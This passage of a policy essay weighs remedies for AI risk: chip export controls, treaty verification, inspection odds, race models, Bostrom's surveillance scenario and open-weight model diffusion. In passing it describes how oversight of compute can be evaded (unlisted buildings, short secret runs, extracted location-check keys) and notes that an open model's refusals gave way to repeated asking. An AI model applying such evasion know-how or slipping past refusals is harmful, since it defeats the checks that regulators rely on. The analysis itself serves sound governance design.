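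On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department extended the controls to chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) describes Megaspeed, which serves Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia and is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

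Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will give a company based in China or certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the threshold also applies across linked data centres, and that chips already installed abroad may need a new authorisation if their use changes. The rule adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

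The rule's threshold equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is 47 times the size of the clusters the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored. At the speed assumed earlier, 750 H100s would pass the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 16 days and reach 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. A Chinese company might also rent chips just below the threshold from several unlinked data centres. The rule makes the largest projects harder but would be a poor substitute for a treaty limit.

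Export controls give the United States something to offer China in negotiations only if it is willing to relax them in return for restraint. The licence requirement currently depends on where a company is headquartered, so a Chinese developer can't escape it by accepting a safety limit. Beijing has threatened countermeasures.

It is hard to tell how much China would concede in exchange for better chips. Bessent says that Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip that Chinese companies can buy under licence, and that they have ordered few because China is trying to develop its own. He thinks China is probably many years behind. If so, American chips should be worth a lot to Chinese developers, but the small number of orders suggests that Beijing may value independence more than a supply that Washington can cut off. Each new restriction gives China another reason to build its own factories. As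 those factories improve, the American offer loses value and there is more chip production to track under a future treaty.

If the United States sold China more chips as a reward for joining a treaty, China could later leave the treaty and use them for a large training run. The United States could reduce that risk by selling chips only for use in monitored facilities.

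## How much monitoring each remedy needs

Every remedy for a shared risk requires some monitoring, but the amount varies greatly. A court can wait for an accident and then ask for the records, whereas a government that bans large training runs has to detect them before they finish. Restricting chip sales to monitored facilities helps only if inspectors can tell what the chips are doing.

### When a harm needs no extra surveillance

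According to Bostrom, governments can deal with a Type-2b harm without stronger surveillance or preventive policing unless the acts that cause it are "very hard to observe". He gives three reasons, using his imagined climate disaster:

- Emissions take time to reach dangerous levels, so nobody has to stop individual polluters in advance.
- The authorities can hold polluters to account afterwards.
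- The remedy still works if a few polluters escape.

Even a state that could observe polluters and perfectly enforce any environmental rule would need other states to adopt similar rules.

Bostrom's counter-example is a "runaway mob" that kills anyone it meets who refuses to join. People join for an ordinary reason, to stay alive, and the mob becomes more dangerous as it grows. He suggests that an invention that made criminal organisations much easier to expand could create a similar problem. Many states already struggle to control organised crime, so they might then need surveillance powers that no state has ever had.

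The mob differs from the polluters because each person who joins helps recruit others. If each violation of a rule leads to an average of 0.5 more, one violation grows to an average of two, including the first. At 0.9 it grows to ten, and at 1 or more, violations can keep spreading until almost everyone joins in. In the race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, players chose Unsafe more often after a rival had done so, though the rival's choice may not have caused theirs. If AI developers behave the same way, a rule for them can withstand fewer violators than a rule for polluters can.

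### Frontier training, deployment and private use

Frontier training is easy to observe in some ways, because it takes thousands of chips in large buildings and only a few companies do it. But Bostrom, discussing lone attackers, also asks whether the authorities could distinguish a dangerous act from one they want to allow. That distinction is harder to make for training, because the same chips can also run models for customers.

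His other conditions hold only if no single model could cause a catastrophe. A court can't hold a developer to account after a disaster that destroys both of them, and one violator out of five laboratories could create most of the remaining risk. A government that takes the possibility of such a disaster seriously has to monitor developers before and during training runs, but it only has to watch companies and data centres, not the public.

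Commercial deployment fits Bostrom's conditions better. An agent's actions usually leave logs, most accidents do only local damage, and the remedy still works if a few firms are careless. The main exception is a fault in a model that thousands of firms use, which requires monitoring the developer. Logs also contain private messages and customer data, so requiring firms to keep them is much less intrusive than requiring firms to send them to the government.

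Private use of AI can be very hard to observe, since someone who runs an open-weight model at home may leave no record that outsiders can see. But when the risk comes from many people gradually handing over decisions to AI, a government has no reason to look for individual violators, because no single decision does noticeable harm. It could follow the trend with surveys and statistics such as labour's share of income. A random sample of 2,400 people is enough to estimate the proportion who leave a given kind of decision to AI to within about 2 percentage points.

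A survey would be useless against a Type-1 risk, such as a model that would let one person at home kill millions. Bostrom's argument for doing without surveillance doesn't apply to such risks.

### What each remedy has to observe

| Remedy | What somebody must observe | About whom | When | What can stay private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | The damage, its cause and, under negligence, the precautions | Companies and users involved in an accident | Afterwards, from existing records | Nearly everything about those who cause no accident |
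| Insurance | Safeguards, the assets at risk and, for agents, what they do | Policyholders | Before cover starts and while it lasts | Most details, from everyone except the insurer |
| Tax | The taxed quantity, such as electricity or compute | Data-centre owners or developers | At regular intervals | What the models do and who uses them, unless the tax depends on it |
| Safety standard | Test results, precautions and serious incidents | Developers that the rule covers | Before training, internal use or release, then continuously | Model weights and customer data, from the public and rivals |
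| Treaty on compute | Where chips are, how large training runs are and what the chips do | Governments, chip makers and data centres | Continuously, and before large runs | Weights and methods, if the checks are good enough |

Liability requires little routine monitoring but a great deal of evidence after an accident. Strict liability requires less evidence than negligence because the court doesn't have to judge how careful the company was. Both rules work better when the law requires companies to keep logs, because a court can't examine deleted ones.

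The information tax officials need depends on what they tax. An electricity tax requires a meter, but no knowledge of what the computers are doing. A tax on capability research requires much more monitoring, because officials have to know how each group of chips' time is divided between research and serving customers. A shared rule limiting the fraction of compute used for research requires the same monitoring.

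Treaties need the most information because governments expect one another to cheat. A limit on chips mainly requires monitoring buildings and shipments. A ban on research, like the one in the MIRI draft, also requires monitoring what scientists work on, and Scher and colleagues would enforce it partly through interviews and whistleblowers. Of the remedies in the table, this comes closest to surveillance of people, although it affects a fairly small profession.

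More domestic surveillance wouldn't necessarily make treaties easier to keep. Bostrom says it might create new ways to verify arms reductions, but finds it equally plausible that stronger surveillance and policing would worsen conflict between states. He points out that governments fought the bloodiest wars with the help of modern taxation, conscription and propaganda.

### How likely detection has to be

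Suppose a laboratory gains $3 billion by breaking a rule and has to pay $15 billion if inspectors catch it. The expected penalty is $15 billion multiplied by the chance of detection, so it exceeds the gain when that chance is greater than 3/15, or 20%. If the laboratory also has to give up the $3 billion, it loses $18 billion when caught, and the required chance falls to 3/18, or about 17%.

No single inspection has to be that good. The table assumes that each inspection independently has a 5% chance of finding the violation.

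| Inspections | Chance that at least one finds the violation | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | $0.8 billion |
| 3 | 14% | $2.1 billion |
| 5 | 23% | $3.4 billion |
| 10 | 40% | $6.0 billion |
| 20 | 64% | $9.6 billion |

Five weak inspections are therefore enough to cancel the gain, but only if they are independent. If the laboratory hides the work in a building that isn't on the inspectors' list, twenty visits to the listed buildings will find nothing. A different kind of check, such as reviewing electricity records, would then help much more than another visit.

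Inspectors can also report violations that never happened. If each inspection had a 1% chance of a false report, an honest laboratory would face an 18% chance of at least one in twenty inspections. A $15 billion penalty for each false report would make compliance expensive too, so the laboratory would have less reason to comply. Inspectors should therefore investigate a suspicious result before anyone imposes a penalty.

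The calculation also depends on how much the laboratory can pay. If it can pay only $5 billion, the chance of detection has to exceed 60%. If it can pay only $2 billion, fines can't deter it even when detection is certain.

Deterrence is much less useful when one violation could be fatal. Suppose inspectors visit once a month at an unpredictable time, and each visit has a 50% chance of spotting a secret training run in progress. They would almost certainly find a run that lasted a year. A two-week run has about a 47% chance of coinciding with a visit, so inspectors have only about a 23% chance of finding it before it finishes.

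A 23% chance of being caught is enough to deter a laboratory that would gain $3 billion and faces a $15 billion penalty. But if the laboratory expects to gain $100 billion, the penalty would have to exceed $430 billion. If it goes ahead for any reason, the training run will probably finish. Inspectors who find evidence later can punish the laboratory for a run that did no damage, but they can't undo a catastrophe. Repeated inspections work well against a violation that lasts for years, such as illegal CFC production, but poorly against one that is over in days. Inspectors must therefore be in place before the start of any run that could cause a catastrophe.

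### Ways to check

Scher and colleagues would locate chips by combining supply records, compulsory reporting, intelligence, power monitoring, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which one party can demand when it suspects another. None of these methods is sufficient alone.

**Chip registers and location checks.** A register lists each chip's serial number, owner and address. Governments could quickly start one for new chips because few companies make them, but finding the millions of chips already sold would be much harder. A register also records only where a chip should be, which may not be where it is.

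A location check can show roughly where a chip is. A server in a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip needs a secret key stored inside it to reply correctly. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. An owner who delays the reply can only make the chip seem further away. The check can show that a chip hasn't moved to another continent, but often can't show that it has stayed on one side of a border. It also fails if somebody extracts the key and uses it elsewhere, which a capable government might be able to do.

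**Power and satellite data.** An H100 chip draws about 700 watts, or roughly twice that including its share of the server and cooling. A million of them need about 1.4 gigawatts, more than a typical nuclear reactor produces, and a site of that size is difficult to hide. Governments can already look for one in satellite images without anyone's permission. But a thousand H100s need only about 1.4 megawatts, as much as many factories use, and the 16 that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored need about as much as a few electric cookers. Power and satellite data also show little about what the chips are computing.

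On-site inspectors can count chips, check how they are connected and examine records. Inspectors already do comparable work at nuclear plants, so this method depends less on new technology than the others. Scher and colleagues think inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to find out whether chips are running existing models or training new ones. They hope that tamper-resistant features in the chips would later allow more uses with fewer inspections. They acknowledge that inspections could leak sensitive information, which is a serious obstacle if the data centre also does military work.

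A developer may be able to prove what its chips did without showing inspectors the whole model. The developer saves records throughout a training run and gives inspectors a short code calculated from them. If it changed the records later, the code would no longer match. The inspectors choose sections of the run at random and rerun them on a computer that both sides trust. If the records were false for 5% of the sections, rerunning 60 sections would give the inspectors about a 95% chance of finding at least one false record.

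The inspectors' computer still has to handle secret data, so both sides have to trust that the data won't leak. Mathematical proofs can verify a claim without revealing anything else, but producing one takes far more computing than the original task, which makes them impractical for a frontier training run. Proofs about declared chips also provide no information about chips the developer never declared.

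**Whistleblower protection.** Employees can report things that monitoring equipment doesn't record, such as an order to falsify a test. If a secret project employs 200 people and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 87%. Real employees' decisions aren't independent, since a company or government can choose loyal people and intimidate them all at once. California's SB 53 protects some employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks. A similar law would do little for someone in a secret military project, so whistleblowers are a more reliable check on companies than on governments.

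An **embedded evaluator** is an outside specialist who works inside a laboratory. Fudenberg and Koh mention that METR, which tests AI models, could track a laboratory's internal research this way. Evaluators could start before anyone builds new chips or signs a treaty, and they would see models months before the public does.

A few evaluators working inside a laboratory can't follow every experiment, so they depend on the laboratory to show them the important ones. Like any auditor, they could also become too friendly with the people they work beside. A promise to admit them, such as Anthropic and OpenAI made in September 2026, is much more useful if it says whom the evaluators may warn and prevents the laboratory from dismissing them for doing so.

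### Whether transparency slows a race

The heads of two laboratories have explained why they want to know what their rivals are doing. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis, who answered "I think so" when asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better but said it was very hard to have an enforceable agreement. Better information about rivals seems likely to help, but in some models it can make a race more dangerous.

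The best-known model of an AI race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and some maximum µ, with every value equally likely. Each also chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI will be safe. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.

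A safe AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster leaves every team with 0. If a rival builds a safe AI, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between them. At *e* = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. The table gives the chance of disaster with two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| What each team knows | Strong enmity, and capability matters a lot (*e* = 1, µ = 2) | Weaker enmity, and capability matters less (*e* = 0.5, µ = 0.5) |
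|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% | 67% |

In both columns, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's. In the first column, a team that knows nothing has an even chance of winning, and cutting safety can't raise that chance enough to justify a less safe AI. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to cut safety. When both capabilities are public, the leader's safety level depends on how far ahead it is. With strong enmity, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of only 0.3, because the second team would otherwise cut its own safety to overtake. Public information is therefore most dangerous when the teams are nearly level.

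This is weaker evidence for secrecy than it first appears, because no regulator can stop a laboratory from knowing what its own models can do. The realistic choice is therefore between the second and third rows, where publishing capabilities raises the risk in one column and lowers it in the other. Armstrong and colleagues argued in 2013 that developers were effectively ignorant of their own capability, because nobody knew how hard it would be to build AI. That is harder to believe of companies that constantly test their models, though they may still not know how far they are from a decisive advance.

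*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) also finds that the effect of revealing rivals' capabilities depends on how close the rivals are. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while those that learn they are close have more reason to take risks. First place among AI models changes hands often, so publishing an exact ranking of the leading laboratories could well encourage them to take more risks.

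*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* supports openness for a different reason. In it, Fudenberg and Koh consider what happens if firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them. Suppose two firms have agreed to develop at half speed, but one secretly goes at full speed for the four months before its next release. It gains a lead of two months of full-speed progress, and keeps that lead even if its rival then also goes at full speed. If an evaluator had told the rival within a month, the lead would have been at most half a month of such progress.

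The length of delay that firms can tolerate depends on the danger. If the hazard is low, they race however quickly they learn about each other, and if it is high enough, they can keep pacing despite any delay. In between, pacing lasts only if the delay is short. With the growth and discount rates used earlier to illustrate the model, and a hazard that stays constant above the safety threshold, the longest tolerable delay is 0.61 time units at a hazard of 0.9 but only 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6. (The units don't correspond to months, so only the comparison is informative.)

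This calculation is too optimistic in assuming that hidden models can't do any damage until their owners deploy them. The attack on Hugging Face mostly involved an unreleased model. Early access for evaluators therefore helps prevent accidents as well as reassure rivals.

Two assumptions explain most of the disagreement about transparency. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can slow down on condition that a rival does the same, but Armstrong and colleagues' teams can't, because each chooses its safety level only once. The teams also learn how strong their rivals are, whereas the firms learn whether a rival has kept to the agreed pace. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can damage trust and make agreements harder to reach.

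A chance to withdraw may also explain why self-knowledge isn't always harmful. In *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (2026), parties to an escalating conflict can give up, unlike the teams in *Racing to the Precipice*, which always compete to the end. The 2026 paper concludes that more accurate self-assessment makes peace more likely and reduces the risk of disaster for outsiders. If the parties start out equal, a small improvement in one party's information has half the effect of the same improvement for both.

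More transparency can still do harm in a race where firms can respond. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm can stop for good, but its rival learns of this only after a delay. If the news travels very slowly, both firms may race until disaster strikes, because neither expects the other to notice a stop in time. If it travels fast, they stop soon after they would have with perfect information.

The result is more complicated if each firm suspects that its rival would never stop. Two firms might then plan to stop on the same day. If each can find out sooner whether the other has stopped, each is tempted to wait a little longer for confirmation before stopping, and if both wait, neither stops. If they can find out faster still, stopping first becomes worthwhile because a reasonable rival will follow almost at once.

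In Fudenberg and Koh's illustration, this harmful middle range exists only if each firm sees a chance of about 7% to 12% that its rival is willing to stop. If a firm puts that chance at 50%, faster news doesn't remove the possibility of stopping. The result is a reason to avoid slow, partial disclosure between bitter enemies, but it is a weak argument against transparency among laboratories whose leaders already say they would like to slow down.

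Evaluators could avoid some of the danger by reporting whether each laboratory has stayed within an agreed limit, but not how capable its models are, so that rivals don't learn who is narrowly ahead. The evaluators would have to report a breach quickly, because rivals who learn of it only after the laboratory has built a large lead would have a reason to race.

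## When incentives are not enough

A penalty changes what people do only if they care about what they would lose and the loss exceeds what they gain. Somebody must also be able to impose it in time. Any of these conditions can fail, even if lawmakers design the penalty well.

### Where incentives fail

Someone who wants mass destruction and is willing to die for it can't be deterred, because even guaranteed punishment would take away nothing they value. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million is like this, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion.

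Overconfidence is a milder problem and probably a more common one among developers. Suppose moving faster adds 0.5 percentage points to the chance of a $1 trillion accident, but the developer believes it adds only 0.005 points. The developer then expects full liability for the added risk to cost it $50 million, when the true expected cost is $5 billion. The amount of a tax collected in advance doesn't depend on what the developer believes.

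A tax also helps when a catastrophe would leave no court, no victims able to sue, or a developer that can't pay damages. But if the danger is large enough, the tax is effectively a ban, because no developer could pay it. Suppose a training run has a 1% chance of killing everyone, and a government values each of 8 billion lives at only $1 million. A tax equal to the expected harm would be $80 trillion, roughly two-thirds of what the world produces in a year.

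Trade penalties can't cost a country more than its trade is worth. If losing all trade with a treaty's members would cost a country 5% of its income, and its leaders think an AI lead is worth 10%, the country will stay out of the treaty. Even a shared interest in safety may not be enough. Bostrom points out that both sides in the Cold War accepted that nuclear war was a real danger, and that scrapping most of the weapons could have saved more than $10 trillion. Decades of effort still produced only limited disarmament.

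Finally, harm can arrive too fast for a treaty to prevent it. Bostrom imagines a laboratory publishing a discovery and a blogger explaining, a week later, how anyone could use it to kill huge numbers of people. Governments might have hours or days to respond, but treaties take years. By the time one reluctant country is ready to sign, another may have changed its mind.

A government has a reason to watch the whole population only if some individuals cannot be deterred. If incentives fail because the court system is ruined, a state is stubborn or time is short, restrictions on a few companies and data centres may be enough.

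### How cheap copies change the problem

A dangerous ability is mainly a problem of ordinary incentives when only a few companies have it, but it becomes a different problem when millions of people do. Suppose one person in a million would use a means of mass destruction, and that these people are as likely as anyone else to obtain it.

| People able to use it | Expected number willing | Chance that at least one is willing |
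|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | More than 99.99% |

If half of the willing people changed their minds, the last figure would fall only to 99.3%. Bostrom estimates that halving their number would reduce the overall risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by perhaps 5 or 10%, because nobody knows whether devastation would require one attacker or thousands.

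Open-weight models spread abilities in this way. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the hacking abilities of two Chinese open models with those of earlier closed ones. The better one, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, matched closed models released four to seven months before it. In 2025 the gap was mostly six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several other estimates.

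| Estimate | Ability compared | How far open models lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

The two hacking estimates come from different tests and models, so they don't show that the gap is widening again. AISI also warns that its result doesn't predict how soon open models will match the large jump that closed models made in April 2026. The general estimates may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis by the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, finds that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks suggest. If that is right, the general lag could be closer to eight months, which is still short compared with the time it takes to pass a law.

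Costs are falling too. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and estimates $0.28 for DeepSeek's open V4-Pro. V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but asking again a few times got around this. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users received the update.

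None of this shows that a lone user can now devastate civilization. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and CAISI, the American government's testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Most people who break into computers also want money, so penalties can deter some of them. But the figures suggest that if a closed model ever gave individuals the power to devastate civilization, governments would probably have less than a year before an open model did too.

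A government that wants to stop such a model from spreading has to act before publication. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. China proposed such controls in October. Shivam (2026) reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that they cover the core technology of models that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, have at least two trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten. The ranking test would not become outdated as training improves, but it would also cover harmless models that rank in the top ten.

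The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* says the White House prefers to ban particular Chinese models. An American ban could keep companies from using a model openly, but it would do little to stop a foreign attacker with a copy.

Developers can also voluntarily delay a release. In August, Abdullahi reported that Z.ai was holding back GLM-5.3's weights to finish its safety work (*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*). By mid-October, Epoch AI already listed GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model at hacking.

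### The case for compulsion

Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, argued that appeals to conscience can't protect a shared resource. He pointed out that society forbids bank robbery instead of asking robbers to be more responsible, and that nobody regrets the robbers' lost freedom. His remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" by the majority of the people affected.

Hardin defined coercion broadly. One of his examples is the parking meter, which lets drivers stay as long as they like but makes a long stay expensive. Much of what he called coercion is therefore an incentive-shifting remedy. His argument for binding everyone still applies to outright bans. In the three-laboratory example, all three would vote for a law that slowed them all, because it takes away an option that each wants the others not to have.

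Countries can't outvote one another in this way. Bostrom argues that effective global governance would remove this problem. In his climate disaster scenario, such governance could compel free-riding states to cut emissions. He also imagines a biological weapon so powerful that one malicious user could kill billions. A single country without adequate controls would then endanger everybody, even if it was well governed and had refused the controls because its constitution protects privacy. Bostrom compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates, though the danger to the rest of the world would be far greater.

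This argument is powerful if the danger is real. People ordinarily accept that liberty doesn't include a right to impose a serious risk of death on others, and it is hard to see why a national border should change that. Bostrom adds that governments can't safely wait for proof, because they would need years to build the necessary institutions and might get only days of warning.

But Bostrom drops Hardin's requirement that coercion be mutually agreed upon. For the narrow purpose of preventing devastation, he says, it would in theory be enough for one superpower to become dominant and impose its own scheme in an emergency.

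### What the High-tech Panopticon would solve

Bostrom uses the High-tech Panopticon to illustrate how far prevention might have to go against individuals. Everyone wears a "freedom tag", and an officer who sees something suspicious can question the wearer, send a drone or call the police. People may take the tag off only in places with enough sensors of their own. The system blurs intimate images and can hide faces until they are needed for an investigation. Software and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse.

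Surveillance is an answer to a Type-1 vulnerability. It would let the police stop a person who is mixing a pathogen at home and doesn't care about prison. It would do little about polluters or people gradually handing decisions to AI. It would not stop two governments from racing, because they would be operating the cameras.

Rare attackers are also hard to pick out. If one person in a million is dangerous and software wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand, screening all 8 billion people would flag 8 million innocent people to find 8,000 attackers. Bostrom guesses that after several cities had been destroyed, the public would accept locking up a hundred innocent people for each real plotter. To meet even that ratio, the software could wrongly flag no more than about one innocent person in 10,000. Human review would reduce the errors, but some plotters would persuade the reviewers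 that they were harmless.

Bostrom thinks the surveillance system might pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime. He presents the system as an illustration and explicitly leaves open whether it would be desirable overall.

### The dangers of control

Bostrom himself lists several reasons for caution. Despots could use surveillance to protect themselves from rebellion, and an intolerant majority could use it to force its beliefs on everyone else. People who think everything they say is on record might become bland and conventional. A world government would reduce useful competition between states and create a single point of failure. If a bad ideology took hold in it, people might never be allowed to try an alternative.

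A world government would be a single point of failure. Suppose, for illustration, that every government has an independent 10% chance of becoming a lasting tyranny. The chance that everyone ends up under tyranny is then 10% with one world government and one in ten billion with ten large states. The real difference is smaller because governments influence one another, but if only one of many states becomes a tyranny, its people can flee to another.

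Bostrom replies that good design could reduce these dangers. Several independent bodies might have to give permission before the system could operate, and each official would see only the information needed for a decision. A careful system built in calm times might also prevent a worse one built in a panic. These points are reasonable, but requiring permission from several bodies helps only if they stay independent, and a government that controls the police may be able to replace them. Bostrom concedes that even an unused system for mass surveillance would risk what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism".

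No existing institution could force the United States or China to stop an AI project without risking a major war, and that war could do the damage that forcing them was meant to prevent.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts the argument's starting point. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), he wrote that he had seen no data series showing that small groups were becoming able to do more damage, and he quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had looked for such a trend and found no strong one. Hanson accepted that looking for new advantages of stronger governance is reasonable, but said scholars should look equally hard for unnoticed disadvantages.

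The lack of a trend is good evidence against claims that individuals have been growing steadily more destructive. It is much weaker evidence against Bostrom's worry about a sudden discovery. Measurements of AI hacking are now closer to the data Hanson wanted, but they cover what models can do in tests, and real-world damage may not follow the same trend.

Hanson's other objection, that "bad cases make bad law", is harder to answer. Suppose compulsion would cut the chance of devastation from 10% to 2%, and permanent tyranny would be as bad as devastation. Compulsion is then worthwhile only if it adds less than 8 percentage points to the chance of such a tyranny. Nobody can estimate either risk that precisely, which is a good reason to prefer limited measures that a government can withdraw.

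### Resilience instead of extraordinary powers

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argue for making society better able to withstand misuse of AI. They consider a government measure more "extraordinary" the more of these features it has: it restricts people because of harm that hasn't happened, it burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and it bypasses the normal democratic process. They don't reject every such measure, but they want stronger reasons for the more extraordinary ones.

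A US government order in June 2026 seems to have had all three. Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* reports that the government told Anthropic to block foreigners from its most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't easily screen its users, so it withdrew both models from everyone. OpenAI then agreed to let the government approve each customer for GPT-5.6.

Some customers responded by looking at open models. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI's combined share of use on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, fell from 55% in January to 33% in June. The order probably explains little of that fall, because it came only in early June and open models were also cheaper. But the episode illustrates how restricting closed models can push users towards open ones, which are harder to control.

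Kapoor and Narayanan call such restrictions brittle because they rely on a single barrier. If open models are only months behind, a government has to keep extending its controls, perhaps to open weights, then to every new model and even to researchers' travel. They would put the effort into defences that work whoever the attacker is, such as AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, rewards for people who report software flaws, and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Software that finds flaws much faster than people can has been free for years, and defenders eventually made good use of it.

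They think governments neglect this work because it requires money, legislation and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. Restricting those companies is also more satisfying because they seem to deserve the burden.

Supporters of compulsion can reply that some attacks have no affordable defence. Defenders may also be slower than attackers. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. Clem Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, thinks such systems could stop millions of other attacks. Papadatos, who opposes publishing models with dangerous abilities, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't adapt that quickly. The Firefox result supports him, since publishing a repair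 can show attackers where the flaw is.

Kapoor and Narayanan can answer that a restriction delaying attackers for six months is useless if hospitals don't use that time. They accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare, so the two sides disagree less about short delays than about lasting controls. Resilience mainly addresses misuse and is a much weaker remedy for the risk that a laboratory loses control of its own system.

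### From disclosure to prohibition

A government can start with measures that restrict people only slightly and adopt stronger ones as the evidence grows. The order below is a judgment based on these arguments.

| Step | Evidence that would justify it | Safeguard that makes it reversible |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of test results, incidents and large training runs | A plausible way for the systems to harm outsiders | The duty expires unless lawmakers renew it |
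| Outside inspection, with public money for defences | Developers miss or hide problems, or tests find dangerous abilities | Inspectors may collect only listed facts and must delete them after a set time |
| Taxes, liability and compulsory insurance | Developers profit from risks that other people bear | Officials revise the rates as they learn more about the damage |
| Approval before large training runs or release | One failure could do more damage than the developer could pay for, or charges haven't changed its behaviour | Officials must decide by a deadline, and developers can appeal to a court |
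| Temporary halt | A system escapes its limits, or a dangerous ability appears before defences are ready | The halt ends on a fixed date unless a court extends it |
| Prohibition | Independent experts find that one run or release could be catastrophic and that no available safeguard is reliable | Lawmakers vote on it every year, and the law states what would end it |

A government shouldn't always try milder measures before stronger ones. If a laboratory discovers that its model can design a pandemic virus, officials should halt the release that day, even if they have never taxed or inspected the laboratory. They can act that fast only if a law already gives them the power and somebody already has the technical skill. Preparing to halt a release is much less dangerous than preparing to watch everyone, because the power to halt applies to a few companies.

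The evidence required before imposing control should depend on how easily a mistaken restriction or a mistaken release could be undone. If a three-month delay costs $2 billion and would prevent a $1 trillion disaster, it is worthwhile when the chance of that disaster exceeds 0.2%. A permanent ban costs far more, so it requires much better evidence. Waiting for damage before acting is reasonable when the damage would be small and repairable, but it is a poor rule for irreversible releases.

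None of these steps requires surveillance of the general population, so it doesn't belong among them. Justifying it would require separate evidence that individuals could cause mass destruction with things they already have, and that neither restricting materials nor building defences would work.

Lawsuits help make restrictions reversible. In the 1990s, the United States treated strong encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to publish it abroad. SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* (2026) describes how a student, Daniel Bernstein, sued and persuaded a judge that code was protected speech. President Clinton loosened the controls in 1996, and regulators loosened them again while the case was still on appeal. Encryption later made online banking and shopping safe. The restrictions ended partly because Bernstein knew about them and could challenge them publicly,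 which would have been much harder if the rules had been secret.

Population control, the cause Hardin favoured most, shows the danger of permanent compulsion. He thought population growth would be ruinous unless society gave up the freedom to have children. Since 1968 the average number of children per woman worldwide has fallen from about five to fewer than two and a half, and most countries achieved this without forcing anyone. China used force and kept its one-child policy until 2015, long after its birth rate had fallen. A yearly vote on the policy would at least have required officials to defend it against new evidence.

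Lifting a ban on open-weight release needs more care than lifting other bans, because a government can't reimpose it on models that people have already copied. The government could first allow security teams to use a model, then let the public use it through the developer's servers, and let the developer publish the weights only if both stages went well.
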